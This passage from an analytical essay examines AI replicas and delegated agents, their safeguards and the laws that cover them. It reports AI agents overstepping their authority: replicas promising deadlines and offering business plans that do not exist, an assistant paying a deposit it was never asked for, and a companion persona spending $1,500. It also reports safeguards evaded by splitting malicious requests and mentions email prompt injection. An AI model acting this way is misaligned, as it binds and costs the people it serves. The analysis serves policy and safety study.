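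Limits on access and permissions work best for hijacked assistants. Ines's assistant cannot leak her bank statement if it cannot open the file, or if its software requires her approval before sending an attachment. These limits make assistants less convenient. An assistant cut off from strangers' messages cannot answer invitations, and a user who has to approve everything may stop reading the requests.

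Such limits would not have stopped GTG-1002, whose operators controlled their own accounts and gave their agents whatever permissions they wanted. The model's provider had to detect the misuse instead, which is difficult when each request looks innocent. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards were less consistent after the user divided the work into small tasks across separate sessions. A ban may also come too late. One consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million mobile-phone SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with a different model, so closing the consultant's account did not shut it down.

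Imitation calls for safeguards on identity. Bonagiri and colleagues want separate consent for collecting a person's data, modelling their mind, simulating their reactions and letting a replica act for them. These requirements would restrain a clinic or a reputable company, but a swindler would not ask for consent. The researchers concede that safeguards inside a product cannot prevent outsiders from building a shadow twin with data they already have. Consent from the person imitated also does not protect everyone else. It is unclear whether the Iranian activist had agreed to the copy of his account, but his contacts would have been misled either way.

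Provenance is a record of where a message, picture or recording came from, such as a digital signature that a camera attaches to a photograph. It can help confirm that a file is genuine, but a missing signature proves little because many genuine files have none. Labels that identify AI-written text may not make it much less persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which they did not. But a label could ruin a romance fraud, because the dating apps' customers were paying to talk to a real person, whereas an argument about policy can be just as good if a machine wrote it.

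Checking someone's identity through a separate channel can defeat even a perfect imitation. A pensioner who gets a desperate call that sounds like her grandson can hang up and ring the number she already has for him. Other checks can confirm that a person is real without showing who wrote the messages or answers. The dating network's workers could show a real person on video even if that person hadn't written the messages, and a survey company could verify a participant's passport and still receive answers from that participant's agent. Strict identity checks would also endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including dissidents in Iran and real rape victims who want to speak on a public forum.

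## Systems that imitate a person and also act for them

Unlike the impostors in most of those cases, a delegated replica has permission to act in the name of the person it imitates, for example by answering her mail or accepting meetings. It is the hardest case for the division by purpose because it could do about half its job without resembling anyone. An ordinary assistant could also answer the mail, but it could not stand in for her at a meeting where people want to hear what she thinks.

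### What is in use and what is only announced

So far, working replicas talk far more than they act. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes several. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the cryptocurrency company Circle, gave an agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications to help him write. He was impressed enough to open the agent to his more than 1,000 employees, who can discuss an idea with it before bringing the idea to him. Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a popular newsletter about product management, refers people who want advice to his replica, Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. Greg Buzek, a retail analyst, charges $30 a month for access to his replica.

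Some teams at Uber built a "Dara AI", a replica of chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi, and rehearsed presentations on it before giving them to him, according to HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO*. Khosrowshahi learned about the replica from a member of staff. Briefly's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi has an AI clone* reports that the engineers won't share the code with him. The replica only helps people prepare, and Khosrowshahi still hears the presentation and makes the decision.

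Replicas of influencers can help sell products. A digital clone of Luo Yonghao, a Chinese entertainer who sells products in live broadcasts, sold $7.65 million worth of goods in six hours, more than Luo himself had sold in an earlier broadcast. The figure comes from newmoney's *Οι CEOs αποκτούν ψηφιακούς «σωσίες»*, a Greek summary of a BBC Future report. Viewers who buy from the clone are relying on Luo's reputation, so a false claim about a product could cost them money and damage that reputation.

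Other systems are still plans. In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that Meta was developing a photorealistic Mark Zuckerberg to talk to employees in his place. Computing's *Meta developing AI version of Mark Zuckerberg for employee interactions* described the technology as in its early stages. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the project is separate from a "CEO agent" that handles tasks for him. Meta therefore seems to be keeping imitation and action in different systems.

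Replicas of ordinary employees are harder to assess, because most of the information comes from people with a commercial interest in them. The start-up Sensay plans to make replicas of departing staff that stay on as consultants. Fusemachines, an AI company, has announced an "AI Twin" that would attend meetings, but an AI drafted Disrupts' article about it, *Fusemachines unveils AI Twin to put digital staff in meetings*, from the company's own announcement. The Josh Bersin Company's *Arriving now the digital twin* (2025) predicted that "within a year we'll have digital replicas of all our key people", and invited readers to enquire about Viven, which makes them. That year has passed, and the users that The Straits Times found were mainly executives, consultants and professors. *AI YOU Town* imagines companies hiring a person's twin for much less than the person would cost, but its prototype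 offers only companionship and advice.

People do not always accept a replica in place of the real person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his replica for student meetings and found that "they actually want to meet me". Executives say that replicas give staff more access to them, but experts quoted in Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) think replicas could reduce that access.

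A replica that can only talk may still make promises. According to EuroZprávy.cz's *Vývoj umělé inteligence vstupuje do nové fáze*, a Czech article that also draws on the BBC, some replicas acting while their owners were away have offered customers business plans that did not exist. The article gives no names or numbers, so we can't tell how often this happens. But withholding a payment card from a replica is not enough to stop it from making commitments on its owner's behalf.

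### Maya's deadline

Bonagiri and colleagues give the fullest analysis of delegated replicas, using an invented example. A designer named Maya buys a product that builds a replica of her from her emails, documents, meeting transcripts, calendar, voice and past decisions. The replica answers mail, attends meetings, settles scheduling conflicts and comments on designs. Her managers and clients like the faster responses, but the replica commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly.

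Bonagiri and colleagues describe four gaps that arise when a replica acts for someone. The fourth, liability, concerns who has to answer for the result, which is largely a legal question. The other three concern what kind of act has taken place. Suppose a client asks whether some packaging can be ready on Friday and receives an email from Maya's account agreeing to that date.

The *source gap* is that the client may not know who produced the email. Maya may have written it, the replica may have written it alone, or the replica may have drafted it for her to approve. These are different acts even if the wording is identical, because Maya would presumably have thought about her week before writing the email herself, while perhaps nobody did if the replica wrote it.

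The *authorization gap* is the difference between what Maya permitted in general and what she would have endorsed in this case. She allowed the replica to settle scheduling conflicts, and a delivery date is arguably a scheduling matter. She would not have agreed to Friday, because her best illustrator is away until then. A list of permissions does not solve this, because the email was within what she had permitted.

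The *interpretation gap* arises when others treat the replica's decision, tone or style as Maya's own. The client concludes from the email that she is confident about Friday, and her team, who were copied in, conclude that she doesn't mind if they work late.

A label such as "sent by Maya's AI" would close the source gap but not the authorization gap, because the replica could still accept the wrong date. Requiring Maya to approve each email would close the authorization gap if she read carefully, but the client might still not know that a machine had drafted the emails.

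Better imitation can make the interpretation gap worse. If the email were stiff and generic, the client might ring Maya to ask whether she had seen it. An email with her usual joke and her usual question about the paper stock suggests that she has considered the job, so the client has no reason to check.

A replica that imitates Maya better would not necessarily make better decisions, so it would not necessarily reduce the harm done when people mistake its emails for hers. The tests with friends suggested that a method that captures someone's style well may be worse at capturing their opinions. A replica may therefore sound like Maya well before it can be trusted to choose like her. Even one that chose exactly as she would could leave her unaware of what it had promised in her name. Bonagiri and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they have not tested it on real recipients.

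### A stand-in that never acts

*From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) proposes a design that avoids some of these problems. Its "twin agent" represents an absent colleague's knowledge, views and way of reasoning, but must never impersonate her or commit her to anything. Andersson and Elmqvist regard successful impersonation as a failure, though it would be the aim for most replicas. If Maya is on holiday and a colleague asks what she would think of a new logo, the twin agent can reply that she would probably find it too busy, but it can't approve the logo for her.

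This largely removes the authorization gap and, if colleagues know what they are talking to, the source gap. The interpretation gap remains. If the team drops the logo because of the reply, it will have acted on an opinion that Maya never held. Similarly, a prediction about Diego could change his treatment even though the clinic's model cannot act.

Andersson and Elmqvist are mainly concerned with the colleague who has to decide whether to believe the reply. Suppose he is surprised, because he thought Maya liked busy designs. There are three possible explanations:

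- The twin agent has an incomplete or inaccurate picture of Maya.
- The colleague doesn't know Maya's tastes as well as he thought.
- The language model has made something up, flattered him or drifted out of character.

All three look the same to him. He could learn from experience when an ordinary assistant tends to be wrong, because he can check whether a booking exists. Andersson and Elmqvist think he can't learn this about a twin agent, since he has no independent access to Maya's views.

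That seems too strong for most offices, because he can check with Maya when she comes back. Uber's employees get such a check routinely, since they present to the real Khosrowshahi after rehearsing with his replica. The problem is serious when nobody asks, or when the person can't be asked, as with Sensay's replicas of staff who have left. Asking may also be awkward, because doubting Maya's twin agent, unlike doubting a spreadsheet, may seem like doubting Maya.

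One remedy is for the twin agent to show what it is relying on. If it links its reply to a project brief in which Maya complained about clutter, the colleague can read the brief and judge whether it applies. Andersson and Elmqvist also want the agent to distinguish clearly between passing on something Maya wrote and inferring what she might think. If the message carried only a label stating that an AI produced it, the colleague would not know which he was getting.

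These proposals come from design discussions during an unfinished project, not from a study of people using twin agents. Andersson and Elmqvist do cite workshops by Hu and colleagues on replicas of managers, which found that closer imitation may unsettle people rather than reassure them. So staff might prefer a less lifelike stand-in anyway, though workshops about imagined systems are limited evidence of how they would react to a real one.

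The design's main drawback is inconvenience. Maya bought her replica to save time, but a twin agent would leave all the decisions until she returned.

### Judging a representative by the outcome

A replica that takes part in decisions for a person needs a standard for representing them faithfully. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a good representative leads the group to an outcome equivalent, on average, to the one the group would have reached if the person had taken part. The replica doesn't have to be a perfect copy of the person to meet this standard.

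They argue that comparing a replica's statements with the person's, one at a time, can be both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because some differences, such as wording, may have no effect on the decision. It can be too lenient because a discussion has several rounds, and small differences in each may add up to a different result. In simplified notation, their measure is:

D = max L(E[Q(outcome with the person)], E[Q(outcome with the replica)])

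Here Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over the ways the discussion might go, and L measures the difference between the two averages. The maximum is over all the decision procedures and valuations under consideration, so a replica has to do well on the hardest of them. Jarrett and colleagues call this measure "representativity", although a lower number means a better representative.

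Suppose Maya and two colleagues vote on whether a project should be due in March or May. One colleague wants March and the other wants May, so the third vote, cast by Maya or her replica, decides. Maya would choose May 90 percent of the time, and her replica would choose it 60 percent of the time. If she values May at 1 and March at 0, the average outcome is worth 0.9 to her if she votes and 0.6 if the replica does, a difference of 0.3. If the client sets the date instead, the vote has no effect and the difference is 0. If we consider only these two procedures and this one valuation, D is 0.3.

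Jarrett and colleagues tried out the idea on data from discussions of British political questions. In groups of three to five, participants each wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers fine-tuned language models to stand in for individual participants and concluded that this was feasible.

The measure captures what matters in a vote better than a comparison of writing styles would, but it counts only what affects the value of the final outcome. A replica that always voted as Maya would, but insulted a client in the process, could get a perfect score unless the valuation included the client's feelings.

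It also compares what the replica does with what Maya would have done, which may differ from what she would endorse. If she tends to give in late in a long meeting and regret it the next day, a faithful replica would give in too. By this standard it would have represented her well, but the authorization gap would remain. A replica that held firm would serve her better but imitate her less accurately, so anyone who builds one has to choose between copying the person's habits and following their considered wishes.

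### Sending an agent to the debate

An experiment with real users shows how delegation can go wrong even when nobody is deceived about who is speaking. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of absent people. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

An agent on Habermolt first interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It can do this without the user knowing that the debate exists. It then writes an opinion, ranks the statements proposed as a shared position, and may propose one itself. The website uses all the agents' rankings to compare the statements in pairs and find a winner.

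Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same content. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory alone, and 0.649 when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were about as similar (0.747), so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model.

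The opinions may be similar because the users agree with each other. Also, only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may have more unusual views. But the pattern resembles that of the survey replicas that stayed too close to the model's default answers. On Habermolt, those default answers affect the result, and 54 agents with much the same opinion can look like broad agreement among 54 people.

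The main safeguard is that users can correct their agents. Each week, the website emails every user about the recent action that a language model rated most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied and some may never have looked, but it's unclear how many fall into each group. A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which affects future debates, but it doesn't change opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. A more active agent leaves more of these to find and fix.

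Habermolt's agents don't copy anyone's voice or pretend to be human, so better labels would not help. The authorization gap arises from an agent's power to speak for someone, whether or not it closely resembles that person.

### Whether the risks add up or compound

A delegated replica has the risks of imitation and the risks of authority, and Maya's case suggests that they can make each other worse. A company that deals with each separately may therefore not keep the total risk manageable.

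Suppose the replica has learned mostly from emails that Maya wrote to clients and superiors under time pressure, so it imitates someone more accommodating than she is. It accepts the Friday deadline in her usual style. The client, who has known her for years, books the printer without calling to check. Maya stopped reading the replica's routine mail months ago, so she doesn't find out until Thursday. Withdrawing then would look like breaking her word, so she and her team work through the night. The email has also gone into her archive. When the replica next updates itself, the email counts as further evidence that Maya accepts tight deadlines, and the replica agrees to the next one more readily. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which a replica's conciliatory replies change both how people see Maya and the data the replica later learns from.

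Maya could have stopped this by rejecting a draft, but she has no chance to do so when the system can send messages without her approval. The client could have questioned a promise that obviously came from a machine, but would not know to do so when the system imitates Maya convincingly.

Losing both checks is much worse than losing either one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the system wrongly accepts ten deadlines a year, Maya catches 80 percent of the mistakes she is shown, and clients query 80 percent of the mistakes they know a machine made.

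| | Client knows it is a machine | Client thinks it is Maya |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya approves each email** | 0.4 bad promises a year | 2 |
| **The system sends by itself** | 2 | 10 |

Either change alone adds 1.6 bad promises to the safest arrangement. Both together add 9.6, compared with 3.2 if the risks simply added up. The calculation assumes that Maya and the client miss mistakes independently. If they tended to miss the same ones, the second check would catch fewer of the mistakes that the first missed, and the risks would compound less.

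Imitation might also reduce mistakes, because a replica that knows Maya's habits could predict which deadlines she would refuse. On these figures, though, the replica would have to cut its wrong acceptances from ten to two to match an assistant that wrongly accepts ten deadlines but identifies itself as a machine.

The combination also helps an attacker. If someone hides an instruction in an email and the replica follows it, the fraudulent reply comes from Maya's real account in a good imitation of her style. A digital signature would confirm that her account sent it, so the recipient might trust it more. Calling Maya would still expose the fraud, but the recipient would have less reason to call.

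Some risks don't increase when a system that imitates a person can also act for them. A thief who steals the archive the replica is based on gets the same private messages whether or not the replica can send mail. If someone rehearses a presentation with the replica and it misrepresents the person, the damage is also limited, as long as the real person hears the presentation afterwards.

Companies can avoid much of the compounding by keeping the two functions apart, as Meta reportedly plans to do. A replica of Zuckerberg that can only talk might still misstate his views, and an agent that handles his tasks might still send the wrong message. But if the agent writes under its own name and in its own style, the recipient has a reason to check the message before acting on it.

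## How laws and safeguards sort AI agents

Legislators have mostly dealt with imitation and action in separate laws, so a system that does both can come under several laws and still cause harm that none of them covers. The laws also use different criteria rather than following any one of the three views. Companion laws sort products roughly by purpose, while other rules depend on the voice or picture a system produces, the size of the model, or how someone uses it. Authority matters mainly when a court decides who pays for a mistake.

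### Three companion laws with three tests

China's Interim Measures on human-like interaction services come closest to the division by purpose. Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character and ways of thinking and communicating to offer the public ongoing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research if they don't involve such interaction. The definition in the December 2025 draft lacked this exclusion, so the regulators moved towards O'Donnell's division as they revised it.

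California's Senate Bill 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers systems that give human-like responses, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition is based on what a product can do rather than its purpose, though the bill exempts bots "used only for" customer service, technical assistance and similar work.

New York classifies a product by what it was designed for. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking about emotions unprompted, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces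 the duties and penalties.

| | China | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 15 July 2026 | Mostly since 1 January 2026 | Since 5 November 2025 |
| Notice that it is an AI | Always | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours |
| Users in crisis | Provider must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Provider must have a protocol and refer users to crisis services | Provider must have a protocol and refer users to crisis services |
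| Enforcement | Regulators, with fines up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, with penalties up to $15,000 a day |

The differences matter for ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not market as a companion even though some users became attached to GPT-4o. New York's law would probably exempt it because of that marketing. California's law may cover it, because it can plausibly meet someone's social needs and people do not use it only for work. The law firm ZwillGen reads California's law as covering any system that can serve social or emotional needs. The Future of Privacy Forum is less certain in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, and expects continuing doubt about whether the law covers general-purpose systems.

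A second California law, Senate Bill 1119, keeps the definition from SB 243, so it may also leave out general assistants. That would be odd, because conversations with a general assistant prompted the law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI. The company publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

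Under the new law, operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that a child's account must by default have no lasting memory of conversations (with some exceptions from age 16) and no push notifications. It must also limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Parents can change these settings. Memory is much of what makes a character believable over several days, as Smallville showed, so turning it off makes a companion less believable.

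Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. California laws normally take effect the following January, so SB 243's weaker duties to minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, probably still apply in December 2026.

China's measures also regulate how a companion behaves. Providers must not flatter users into dependence or aim to replace human contact. They cannot offer minors virtual relatives or partners, which would rule out the replica that a dying mother leaves for her young son in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's thought experiment. A provider that closes a service must tell users in advance, so Karl could say goodbye to his artificial friend. But the article on closure doesn't mention updates that change a character's personality. Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Chinese social science journal, want clearer definitions and different duties for companies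 that serve users directly and those that only supply such companies.

### Laws that protect a face or a voice

The companion laws mainly protect the user. Someone whose replica talks to other people must rely on likeness laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. The act protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness, and it counts a simulated voice as that person's voice. It also makes people liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. That rule is much harder to apply to a general assistant, for which imitating voices is one of many functions, than to a voice-cloning app.

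Two proposals would extend this kind of protection. In the United States, the NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over highly realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance. Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, which would last for 50 years after death. The European Union has a narrower ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers both assistants and companions.

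These rules all concern how someone looks or sounds, except that the ELVIS Act also protects names. A text replica needs neither a face nor a voice. The copy of the Iranian activist deceived his contacts through his writing style and his account, and the clinic's model of Diego has only his history and habits. A man who builds a sexual companion from his former partner's messages could avoid most likeness laws by leaving out her pictures and voice.

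European data protection law helps more, because people can ask to see, correct or erase personal data that an organisation holds about them. But it doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so the former partner might escape it. It also generally doesn't protect the dead. Bonagiri and colleagues add that existing rules mainly regulate data, automated decisions and actions, rather than a model's claims about someone's mind.

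China may address some of this with separate rules on digital virtual humans, which its internet regulator released for comment in 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, describes the draft rules as filling in the rules for virtual figures that present a personality.

### Rules for models and for uses

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that release general-purpose models have the same duties whether customers use the models to build a booking assistant, an artificial friend or anything else. Since August 2025, these companies have had to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

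The Act's high-risk category depends on use and covers AI for purposes such as selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness and pricing health insurance. If an insurer used the model of Diego to set his premium, that use would be high-risk even if the software were unchanged. This is close to what defenders of the division by purpose want, since it classifies the deployment rather than the model. But the high-risk duties would not protect Diego in December 2026, because amendments that year postponed them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

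Neither set of duties depends mainly on what an agent can do unsupervised. A coding agent that could take a company's website down overnight would rank near the top of the autonomy scales, but website maintenance is not on the EU's high-risk list. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so autonomy affects how a company must run a system more than whether the rules cover it. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) say a gap of this kind exists because the major regulations predate the widespread use of agents. They run an auditing business, so they benefit if companies think the law leaves work for auditors.

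### Does a replica have to identify itself to a friend?

Suppose Ines lets a replica answer messages from an old friend, who thinks he is writing to her. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, may require the replica to tell him it is an AI. Companies that build AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty covers the people the system interacts with, whether or not they are customers, so read literally it includes the friend.

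If Ines reads each draft and sends it herself, the replica probably isn't interacting with him directly, so the duty would not apply. Her approval makes a legal difference, as the second view would suggest, but the friend may be just as mistaken about who chose the words.

The duty belongs to the company that built the replica. Article 50 also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose them, but the Act exempts personal, non-professional use, and the deepfake rule covers only images, audio and video. A separate rule covers text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, so it does not apply to private chats.

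American companion laws are even less clear about the friend. California requires a notice if "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot" would be misled, and does not specify that this person must be the customer. But a court would first have to accept that software for answering Ines's messages is a companion chatbot. New York defines a user as someone who uses an AI companion for personal purposes, and a man who thinks he is writing to Ines probably does not count as one.

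An older California law, in force since 2019, more clearly protects people who don't use a companion service. It bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law could apply to a dating service that sells messages from fake people, but not to a replica that only chats with a friend.

### Who answers for a promise

With notice, the friend knows who is speaking, but notice doesn't determine who has to keep the promise. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) resolved that question for a company's own chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the chatbot also linked to a page on the airline's website which said that customers could not claim the discount after travelling.

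Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that claim because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650, plus interest and fees.

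The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that costs money to someone who reasonably relies on it. It did not have to find that the chatbot had made a contract. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would be hard for another company to avoid. That reasoning did not depend on whether the chatbot had a personality.

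The legal position is harder to settle when the assistant acts for a customer. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as brokers and employees. Under the standard American definition he cites, two people agree that one (the agent) will act on behalf of the other (the principal) and under the principal's control. Software cannot consent, so it doesn't meet this definition, but Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong. An assistant may have information its user lacks, have to interpret vague instructions, serve someone else's interests or hand work to other agents.

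Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether every website is acceptable, when the agent must report back, or whether it can hire help. A human agent would face the same questions, and courts have long experience answering them.

Ines's assistant paid a restaurant deposit when she had only asked about a vegetarian meal, and the case shows both the usefulness and the limits of the comparison. A principal is bound by what she authorised (actual authority). She may also be bound by an act she did not authorise if her own conduct gave the other side good reason to think she had (apparent authority). The restaurant received a confirmation from Ines's address and money from her account, so it might well be entitled to keep the deposit. Ines could have claimed the money back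 from a human assistant who overstepped. She cannot sue software, so she bears the loss unless the company that made or runs the assistant is liable.

Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to settle who is liable.

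Agency law may also bind people to commitments that their delegated replicas had no authority to make. Bonagiri and colleagues would require Maya to give separate authorisation before her replica can accept contractual commitments. But this limit may not protect her if the client doesn't know about it. The client can argue that an email from her account, in her usual style, gave him good reason to believe she had agreed to Friday. A more faithful imitation would strengthen his case. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did.

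Maya might then blame the company that made the replica, and the company could reply that the replica had learned its habits from her emails. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want records that show whether an action came from the person, the replica, a human using the replica, or an institution relying on it. Such records would help a court trace the mistake, but the court would still need a rule for deciding who pays.

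### A friend with a payment card

Suppose a company adds a persona called Robin to its general assistant. Robin acts like a cheerful friend to a user named Karl. It remembers his late wife, asks how he slept, and can pay for things with his card. The company advertises it as a way to get errands done. One evening Karl says that the house feels empty. Robin suggests a cruise, Karl says that sounds nice, and Robin pays a non-refundable deposit of $1,500.

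| Rules | Do they cover Robin? | Do they help with the deposit? |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Yes, because ongoing emotional interaction removes the exemption for work assistants | Possibly, through a ban on manipulation and a duty to intervene in serious financial losses |
| California's SB 243 | Very probably | No |
| New York's companion law | Uncertain, because the company markets Robin for errands | No |
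| EU AI Act | Yes, for notice and the duties on the underlying model, but not as a high-risk system | Only if the manipulation is serious enough for a ban |
| Likeness laws | No, because Robin imitates no real person | No |

China's measures fit the combination best. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that a company must assess safety before it adds human-like interaction to an existing service, so adding Robin's persona would require an assessment even though the assistant was already on sale. Financial regulations would also apply. But the measures don't define a serious loss, and $1,500 may not be one. Latham & Watkins also doubt that the measures reach companies outside China.

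The same product could count as a companion in Los Angeles and a productivity tool in New York, where the company has a reason to keep advertising errands and say little about friendship. Other rules conflict more directly. If Karl faced a serious loss, China would require the company to contact his guardian or emergency contact. In Europe, telling his daughter about his spending without his consent could breach data protection law. To comply with both, the company would have to make different versions of Robin.

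The deposit could easily be left uncovered by any of these rules. A notice that Robin is an AI wouldn't help Karl, who already knows. The EU bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A friendly suggestion to a lonely man may not count as either. Payment rules generally depend on whether the customer authorised the transfer, and Karl gave Robin his card and said that a cruise sounded nice. Robin's friendship may have made him more willing to agree, but the payment rules do not address that influence, and the companion laws in New York and California do not cover the payment.

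A safeguard in the software could deal with both. The company could require Karl to approve every payment on a plain screen outside the conversation, with the price and refund terms but without Robin's voice or name. He would see that the deposit was non-refundable before he paid, and he could refuse without feeling that he was turning down a friend. European payment law already provides some of this protection by requiring many online customers to confirm the amount and recipient with their bank, although it was not written with artificial friends in mind.
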